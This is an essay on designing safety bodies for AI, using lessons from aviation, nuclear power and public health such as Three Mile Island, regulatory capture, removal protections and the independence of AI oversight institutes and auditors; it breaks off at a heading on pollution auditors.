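# How to design a multidisciplinary safety organisation for AI: governance, expertise and stakeholder inclusion in aviation, nuclear power and public health

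## What safety bodies do and how their effectiveness can be judged

A high-hazard industry is one in which a single failure can kill many people, or harm people who had no part in it. Commercial aviation and nuclear power are the standard examples. Making medicines and vaccines also qualifies, because one contaminated batch can reach thousands of patients. A safety body is any organisation, public or private, whose job is to prevent such failures or learn from them. Public health fits the definition a little loosely, because the hazard is often a disease, which no company makes and nobody can license. But the agencies that track and contain outbreaks draw on a similar mix of professions.

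Some safety bodies are regulators, meaning public bodies that can set binding rules, grant or refuse permission, and impose penalties. Others have none of these powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and recommends changes, but a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has the power to ground an aircraft type.

### Four jobs

Safety bodies do four jobs, which public debate often groups together as "oversight". Licensing authorities write the rules and decide whether an aircraft, a reactor or a drug may enter use. After licensing, inspectors and auditors repeatedly check what a company does against the rules or a standard. Investigators explain what happened when something has gone wrong, and usually make recommendations. Advisers give an expert opinion and leave the decision to someone else.

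| Job | Aviation | Nuclear power | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules and licensing | The FAA certifies new aircraft types | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors | The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency authorises medicines |
| Inspecting and auditing | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee their airlines | Resident NRC inspectors work full time at each US plant | Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration visit drug factories |
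| Investigating accidents | The NTSB investigates crashes | A presidential commission investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | Officers of the US Epidemic Intelligence Service trace outbreaks to their source |
| Advising | The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee advises the FAA | The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the NRC | The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advises UK health ministers |

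One organisation often does several of these jobs, and they can conflict. An office that has licensed a reactor design has a stake in that design being sound, so it is a poor judge of an accident involving it. An advisory committee has less to defend, but it cannot force anyone to follow its advice.

In nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, governments have put most of this machinery in place. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that in all four industries government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products meet that level, and government or third-party inspectors check at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI companies, by contrast, mainly govern themselves, under government oversight that rests mostly on voluntary commitments. Three public bodies now do much of the official work on frontier AI, the most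 capable general-purpose models at a given time:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and studies their risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and writes voluntary guidance; it now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported.
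- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules of the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models.

Only the EU AI Office is a regulator. The British and American bodies test models and advise, but neither can stop a company from releasing one. The American body also had no statutory basis in June 2026, when a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

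### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut while cooling water poured through it. After two minutes the emergency pumps started automatically and injected 1,000 gallons a minute, which was plenty even with the valve open, according to Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. But the operators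 were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system at the right pressure. The level was high and they had been trained not to let the tank fill, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam was driving water up into the pressurizer while the core was running dry. The operators took well over two hours to realise that the valve was open. By then the core had overheated and begun to break up, and part of it melted.

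Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which published its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), that October. The commission is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other members were a professor of nuclear engineering, a lecturer in mechanical and aerospace engineering, a physician, a sociologist, a professor of journalism, a Washington lawyer, the governor of Arizona, the honorary chairman of Texas Instruments, the president of the steelworkers' union, the president of the National Audubon Society (a conservation group) and Anne Trunk, who lived in Middletown. Carter's order barred full-time executive branch employees from membership. Members' views on nuclear power ranged from strongly for to strongly against,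 and Kemeny admitted that he had never heard of the NRC before his appointment.

The Kemeny Commission's members relied on a full-time staff of more than 60, including engineers, physicians, sociologists, journalists and lawyers, who took over 150 sworn depositions in six months. Congress gave the commission the power to demand documents and testimony. Early reports had blamed the operators. The commission agreed that their actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, for which it held the plant's owner, its suppliers and the NRC responsible.

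### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Whether a safety body works depends partly on its official purposes, which can include more than safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) notes that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority aims for choice and value for money for passengers as well as the highest safety standards. The UK nuclear regulator's strategy includes inspiring public confidence in its own work, but a body could inspire confidence while doing badly on safety. Even if prevention is all that counts, three things make it hard to measure.

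The first is that accidents are rare, and a short run of good years proves little. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the "rule of three". Suppose that each reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) carries the same small probability p of a meltdown, independently of all the others. The chance of getting through n reactor-years without a meltdown is then (1 − p)^n. The highest p that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

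(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A record of 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown therefore cannot exclude a rate of 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The United States had 72 reactors in operation in 1979, and that rate would mean a meltdown every four or five years. The same fleet would have to run for more than 400 years without a meltdown to exclude a rate of one in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

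The nuclear industry had made the same mistake as the surgeons. By 1979 American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years with no evidence of injury to any member of the public, and the Kemeny Commission wrote that the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". But 400 reactor-years without a serious accident are still consistent with a rate as high as one in about 133 reactor-years. Better evidence was available in the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, a government-commissioned analysis of how equipment failures and human errors could combine into accidents. It put the odds of an accident like Three Mile Island high enough that, the Commission concluded, one "should have been expected" within those 400 reactor-years. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

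This points to a weakness in the rule of three, which uses only the count of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should start from an informative prior, an estimate built on everything else they know, and then adjust it using the clean record. The paper also warns that a cautious upper limit can distort later decisions that rely on it. A regulator that treated 3/n as the likely accident rate would reject almost any new design simply for being new. The argument seems statistically sound, but it is hard for institutions to apply because somebody has to choose the prior, and experts who shared the industry's conviction in 1978 would have chosen an optimistic one.

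The rule also assumes that the trials resemble one another, which is roughly true of reactors of one design but much less true of frontier AI. Companies replace their frontier models within months, and a clean record with one model is only weak evidence about the next.

Even an accident does not settle whether a safety body has been effective. At Three Mile Island, between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while some 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling system. One projection cited by the Kemeny Commission put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7 among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would eventually die of cancer anyway. No statistical method could detect so small an effect. A licensing official could fairly call the containment a success, while a critic could fairly cite the wrecked reactor and a cost of at least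 a billion dollars.

The second obstacle is that reforms are often introduced together. In the years after the accident, the NRC and the industry overhauled operator training, improved control-room instruments, stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, started regular emergency drills, strengthened enforcement and founded an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to check the plants. The NRC says these changes made reactors significantly safer. It may well be right, but it is assessing its own work. The changes also reached the whole American industry, leaving no comparable group of unreformed plants, so nobody can tell from the national record how much each change contributed.

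The third obstacle is that technology improves regardless of what safety bodies do. Airliners became safer in the 1960s partly because jet engines fail less often than piston engines, and that improvement would have happened under a fairly wide range of regulators. The control room at Three Mile Island had so little modern information technology that the next generation of plants would probably have been easier to run even if the NRC had changed nothing.

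### What people measure instead

Because accidents are a poor measure, safety bodies and their critics rely on more frequent events, most commonly inspection findings. But the number of violations found depends on how thorough the inspector is as well as how bad the plant is. Findings also measure compliance, which may have little to do with the danger. When the accident at Three Mile Island began, two valves on the backup feedwater lines were closed, and running the plant in that state was a "flat violation" of its licence, according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Yet Kemeny reported that open valves would not have made a great deal of difference. The decision to cut the emergency cooling destroyed the core, and the plant's written procedures could be read as supporting that decision.

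Near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, are more frequent than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut the emergency water, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and that someone shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, understood what had happened and warned in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. His memorandum, written 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, got lost between two departments of the company. An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out the problem on paper, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and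 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. No warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A count of near misses would have included Davis-Besse but would not have shown the failure to act on it. Counts are also ambiguous, because a rise may reflect more danger or more willingness to report.

A safety body can measure that willingness by asking what share of incidents a company reported before an outsider discovered them, or by surveying employees on whether they feel able to admit a mistake. An honest company will have a worse-looking record, so a body that rewards low numbers will teach people to keep quiet. Honest reports can also be wrong. On the first day of the Three Mile Island accident, the utility played down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious, but the Kemeny Commission found no systematic cover-up, and some official sources were themselves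 confused about the facts. In AI, reporting to the US government is still largely voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, written by CAISSI and two other agencies, for incidents during the training and evaluation of models, which include notifying the government.

Investigators and advisers, who cannot compel anyone to act, often cite the share of their recommendations that others have adopted. Modest recommendations raise this share because they are the easiest to accept. The share also depends on what counts as adoption. Carter said that he agreed "fully with the spirit and intent" of the Kemeny Commission's proposals and, as Physics Today reported, asked Congress for $65 million to carry out safety measures. But the most controversial proposal, to replace the five-member NRC with a new agency under a single administrator,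 was never adopted. The Commission had warned that technical fixes would achieve little if the same organisations carried them out with unchanged attitudes, and a change in attitudes is hard to measure by counting adopted recommendations.

All these measures depend on safety bodies publishing their findings. In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre's testing is good or whether any company changed a model because of it.

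Because a safety body's results are so hard to interpret, anyone designing or judging one has to look closely at who governs it, who works in it, and who else it hears from before making decisions.

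## Independence from promotion, industry and politicians

People who call a safety body independent may mean that it has no duty to promote the technology it oversees, that the industry has not captured it, or that the government of the day cannot easily dismiss its leaders or put pressure on them. A captured body serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. A body can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. In 1979 the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and its commissioners had legal protection against dismissal, yet the Kemeny Commission found it far too attentive to the industry's growth. In 2025 few members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the US government reported ties to manufacturers, but the health secretary dismissed the whole committee in a day.

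### Taking away the duty to promote

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and making sure the plants were safe. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, several of the AEC's own reactor scientists testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as the agency claimed. Critics argued that an agency with a stake in the success of nuclear power could not judge such doubts fairly. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and moved its research and promotion to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress moved licensing and inspection, along with most of the staff who did that work, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

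Five years later the Kemeny Commission found that the split had changed less than Congress intended. One serving NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. A company needed a construction permit to start building and an operating licence several years later, and the NRC did the full safety review only at the second stage. By then the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which made reviewers reluctant to order major changes. The NRC also labelled a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three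 Mile Island's second unit began commercial operation. NRC staff classed the request as generic and licensed the unit two years later without resolving it.

The staff had brought these habits from the AEC, and none of the habits depended on a legal duty to promote nuclear power. An agency whose most visible product is licences will also tend to see a delayed licence as a failure.

Japan kept promotion and regulation in the same ministry for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, founded in 2001, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. Officials rotated between the ministry's offices, so someone who inspected reactors one year could be promoting them a few years later. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, the Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an investigation commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa,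 a physician. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and described the relationship between the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as a typical example of "regulatory capture". For example, it found that regulators had told operators they need not plan for a long loss of all electric power, which destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The regulators had then asked the operators to write the justification for leaving it out.

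In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission of five members attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of the first staff came from the old agency, as most of the NRC's had come from the AEC. Even so, in November 2024 the authority rejected the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, the first such refusal under the rules written after Fukushima. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though we can learn little from it about the quality of the authority's approvals.

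The equivalent American reform in aviation was narrower than people often suppose. A 1958 law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. After an earlier fire, the NTSB had recommended fire detection and suppression in cargo holds of that type, but the FAA had declined to require them because of the cost. That October Congress struck the word "promoting" from the FAA's list of duties and put safety at the top. But it left in place the similar duty of "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics".

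### The argument for a promotional duty

Many supporters of nuclear power draw the opposite lesson from this history. They argue that people blame the official who licensed a reactor if it melts down, but rarely blame the regulator when a company gives up on a safe reactor because licensing takes too long, even though a coal plant may run in its place and the smoke may kill people every year. A regulator that answers only for accidents therefore has a reason to ask for too much proof. This incentive would affect even fair-minded officials who don't dislike the technology.

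In support, President Donald Trump's May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that companies had completed 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

These figures show that construction collapsed, but not that the NRC caused the collapse. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1970s, and interest rates and construction costs rose. The two completed reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Their supplier, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt before they were finished. In January 2023 the NRC certified a small reactor designed by NuScale, but that November NuScale and its customers cancelled the first project because too few utilities wanted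 the power at the price. Licensing is expensive, and NuScale estimated that it spent about $500 million on its application. The NRC was therefore one obstacle among several, and probably not the largest.

Congress had already required the NRC, through the ADVANCE Act that President Joe Biden signed in July 2024, to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and would "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Trump's order went further. It set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, required the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and to cut staff, and reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. It also made the NRC's work part of a plan to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

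The difference between the Act and the order matters for any safety body. A regulator can weigh a technology's benefits in each decision and still refuse an unsafe design. Weighing benefits this way answers the complaint about excessive caution fairly well. Under a national production target, however, every refusal counts against the agency's success, as every delayed licence did at the NRC before 1979. A deadline alone is less harmful, because an agency can meet it by refusing an incomplete application, but combined with staff cuts and a target it puts strong pressure on the agency to approve.

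### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Applied to a safety body, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A regulatory decision is worth a lot to each company and little to each member of the public. Suppose that a rule would cost ten companies $50 million each and spare 300 million people harm worth $3 each. The rule would do $900 million of good for $500 million, but nobody will spend a day at a hearing for $3.
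2. The companies will therefore organise, hire experts and attend every meeting, while the public mostly will not.
3. Officials need things that organised companies can supply. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and a regulator's staff need technical information, a quiet working life and perhaps a later job.
4. Officials tend to favour those who can supply what they need.

It follows that regulation will drift towards what the industry wants, even if no one takes a bribe.

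Stigler's evidence came from economic regulation, which controls who may enter a market and on what terms. He found that in the 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less. Companies in such markets often want more regulation because it keeps rivals out. In safety regulation, the usual complaint is that companies obtain weak rules or enforcement, although a large company may welcome an expensive safety rule that a smaller competitor cannot afford.

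In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, argued that scholars had diagnosed capture too easily. They said that anyone claiming capture must establish what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about. They also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulator, from weak capture, in which industry influence does harm but the regulator still does more good than harm. Abolishing the regulator makes sense only under strong capture, and they thought weak capture was more common and could be limited.

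Their reply seems right about the evidence. Stigler's first premise also fails after a disaster, when millions of people pay attention at once. Congress and the Diet passed the reforms of 1996 and 2012 after accidents, and a simple version of the theory would not have predicted either. But the industry keeps paying attention after the public has lost interest, which takes a year or two.

The Kemeny Commission's findings show how demanding the test is. From 1975 the NRC considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents, but opposition from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, delayed them. During the accident at Three Mile Island, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion. The delay comes close to meeting all three conditions. The NRC's reluctance to order changes to a finished plant does not, because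 it would arise even if the company never contacted the agency. Only an earlier safety review would have helped with that reluctance, although limits on lobbying would have helped with the instruments.

Southwest Airlines is a clearer case, and it happened after Congress had removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties. In 2007 the airline found that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let the aircraft keep flying, and two of his own inspectors later took the matter to Congress. The airline's manager for regulatory compliance was a former inspector from the same FAA office. The FAA had also been calling airlines its "customers", a practice it later dropped. The public interest was clear, because the FAA itself had ordered the inspections. The tie between the airline and the FAA office was personal,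 so changing the agency's list of duties would not have removed it.

### Protection from the government of the day

Politicians can also distort safety decisions. The next election usually comes before the next accident, so a president or minister may gain from a quick approval and leave office before anyone learns whether it was a mistake. Legislators have tried several ways to limit this pressure.

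Fixed terms keep officials in office when a government changes. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits most of the commission. This protection lasts only until the term ends. In 2014, the Japanese government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist on the Nuclear Regulation Authority whom utilities considered too strict about earthquakes. One of the two new members had received research money from the nuclear industry. Limiting officials to one long term would avoid this problem.

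Rules on party balance give the opposition some influence. No more than three of the five NRC commissioners may belong to one party, and the same limit applies at the NTSB. Members from the other party see the internal documents and can publish a dissent. However, the rule does not force a president to fill the remaining seats.

If an official can be removed only for cause, the president needs a reason such as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the wording in the laws on the NRC and the NTSB. A policy disagreement does not count. Without this protection, a fixed term limits how long an official may stay but does not prevent an earlier dismissal.

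An agency's independence also depends on where its budget comes from. The Federal Reserve is funded by its own earnings and needs no annual vote from Congress. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of the NRC's costs, but Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend, so the fees do not make it independent of politicians. Taking money from regulated companies also creates difficulties of its own.

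All these protections weaken democratic accountability. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, and if they also cannot blame the president for a commissioner's mistakes, nobody they elected is responsible for those mistakes.

### A board or a single head

Most of these devices suit a board better than a single head. Staggered terms and party balance both require several members. A company or president trying to influence a board must also persuade several people, any of whom may object in public.

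The Kemeny Commission nevertheless wanted a single administrator to replace the five-member NRC, because it found that the commissioners isolated themselves from licensing and from managing the agency. They delegated most of their judicial work to an appeal board and decided only about a quarter of licensing cases themselves. The main offices worked separately and exchanged little information. Several offices knew that the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators, but none was responsible for acting on it.

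The Kemeny Commission proposed an administrator who would serve a long term that did not coincide with the president's, but whom the president could dismiss at any time. It was willing to give up protection from politicians to get one person clearly in charge, and it also proposed a separate committee to watch the new agency. President Carter's reorganisation plan of 1980 was a compromise that kept the regulator's five commissioners but gave the chairman more control over the staff and sole command in an emergency.

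The FAA has long had a single administrator, with a five-year term. Michael Whitaker, whom the Senate confirmed in October 2023, resigned on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Nine days later an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had to respond to its worst accident in years without a permanent leader, though there is no reason to think the vacancy caused the collision. A board can carry on after losing one member. A single head seems better for a body that must act within minutes, but a board with a strong chairman seems safer for one that grants licences over months.

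### The dismissals of 2025

Three cases in 2025 tested the legal protections. In May the White House removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman, while the board was investigating the Washington collision. On 13 June, three weeks after the executive order on nuclear regulation, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the NRC whose term ran to 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

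The law governing each body required a cause for dismissal, but this protection immediately failed in practice. The NTSB and the NRC continued to work with their remaining members, which is an advantage of a board. But dismissing one member also affects the others. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, another NRC commissioner, Bradley Crowell, said he could be fired on any given day for reasons unknown to him. An official in that position may hesitate to refuse an approval even if nobody asks them to grant it.

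The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. Its role is advisory, but once the government adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine. Members serve four-year terms, and the law does not protect them from removal. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later named eight replacements. In December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn.

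Kennedy justified the dismissals as a defence of independence from industry and accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest. The record does not support so broad a charge. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members who disclosed a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. If conflicts had been the real problem, Kennedy could have removed only the members who had them. He also complained that without replacing every member the administration could not appoint a majority of the committee until 2028, but staggered terms are meant to prevent such rapid turnover.

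### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court settled much of the legal question on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, leaving only two Republicans. FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms with the usual protection against removal. The dismissal letters did not mention neglect or misconduct and said only that the commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, 2026). One of the dismissed commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld this protection.

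The Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own" and so must be responsible to him, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that the Constitution's text and history and the Court's precedents allow Congress to limit the reasons for removal. The majority kept only the 1935 ruling's point that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the president's power of removal. The decision could affect dozens of agencies, though the Court signalled that the Federal Reserve may be different, as Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies* explains.

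The NRC issues licences and fines, which are executive acts, so it is fairly clear that the president can now remove its commissioners at will, regardless of their statute. The NTSB has a better argument against at-will removal, because it cannot make rules or punish anyone. But it conducts official investigations and can demand evidence, which a court might well consider executive power.

The majority's case rests on accountability. Voters can judge the results of many policies within a presidential term, but rarely those of decisions that make catastrophic accidents likely, because the accidents may come decades later. Boards still have some value, because a president who wants to replace one must publicly dismiss several people, find successors and have the Senate confirm them.

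### The bodies that oversee AI

No large AI body in the United States or Britain has all three kinds of independence. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on using AI in public services and the wider economy. The department that houses the institute thus tests AI companies' products while also wanting those companies to help the British economy. The institute has no statute of its own, so a minister could change its remit by announcement.

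The institute also depends on the companies for early access to models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. There is little sign so far that this dependence has silenced it. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) and published the result, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Britain could give the institute more security by modelling it on the British nuclear regulator, which became a separate public corporation in 2014. Ministers generally may not direct that regulator's individual safety decisions.

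The American institute moved further towards promotion. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped "Safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An organisation with that task is an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. The change of name is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's testing, however.

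On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), its stated task is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" while protecting Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff. The president can dismiss any of them, though his power to dismiss the FTC's chairman was in doubt until the Slaughter decision.

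Clayton has defended combining promotion with safety by pointing to aviation. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That fairly describes the FAA before 1996, but it omits why Congress changed the agency's duties. It also omits the AEC, where the same combination failed.

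The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. One co-chair of those advisers is David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor. His background is a reason to look for industry influence but does not prove it. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (KUNR, 2026) reports that he has backed AI executives' warnings and the idea of a slowdown, while telling the companies to stop pretending that they need permission.

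The task force has taken some action on safety. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one leader is to build a system for the companies to report breaches and other failures, as Stan describes. On 3 December the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps are useful but depend on the president's continued interest. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported, so an adviser who found the danger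 serious would have to tell him he was wrong.

White House priorities may also influence law enforcement. In the autumn of 2026, the Justice Department formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force as its main contact with the White House group. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, prosecutors should, on request, tell the task force when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. This notice can prevent duplicated work and give political appointees a chance to intervene early, though nothing published so far shows that they have done so.

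Several politicians have called for a separate AI regulator. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body to license advanced models, with strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent capture. More recently Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause until a new cabinet agency exists, and Senator John Thune has called for an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that after the Slaughter decision the president could fire the official in charge at will under each of these plans. Conflict-of-interest rules would still be lawful and useful, but they address influence from industry, not from the White House.

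Gadinis would instead copy international accounting. Professional accounting bodies founded a standards committee in London in 1973, and for decades it worked like a club. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who had left their firms. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. An AI board on this model would write the rules, and auditors would check whether each company followed them. In Gadinis's account, the accountants reformed their committee because the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules until they did. The difficulty is that AI companies would probably need similar pressure, which in the United States would have to come from officials the president can dismiss at will, or from the states.

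Congress could also put an AI examiner inside the legislative branch, where the president could not remove its head. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is led by an official who serves for 15 years and whom only Congress can remove. A similar body for AI could inspect and report, but it could not license models, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive power to an official whom it can remove. In 1978 the office criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to look for danger signals in the operating records of nuclear plants. The NRC had done nothing about this by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

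## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gadinis's plan for AI, like the accounting system it copies, relies on private auditors to check each company. In a third-party audit, an outside organisation compares a company's products or conduct with a standard and reports what it finds. Internal auditors are not third parties because they work for the same management as the teams they check, though they may be careful and fairly independent of those teams.

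In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose that client, and other companies may avoid it too. An auditor who depends on a client's goodwill may also unknowingly interpret ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

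### Honesty, competence and access

An audit can also fail when the auditor is honest. Suppose a company asks an auditor whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor needs to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. Even a biologist may reach the wrong conclusion if the company provides only the public version of the model, which refuses such questions, and not the version without safeguards.

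Each failure needs its own remedy, because changing who pays may make auditors more honest but won't teach them biology or give them access to the company's files. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that private evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. This dependence puts pressure on evaluators to soften their findings, even if a charity pays their salaries.

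### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

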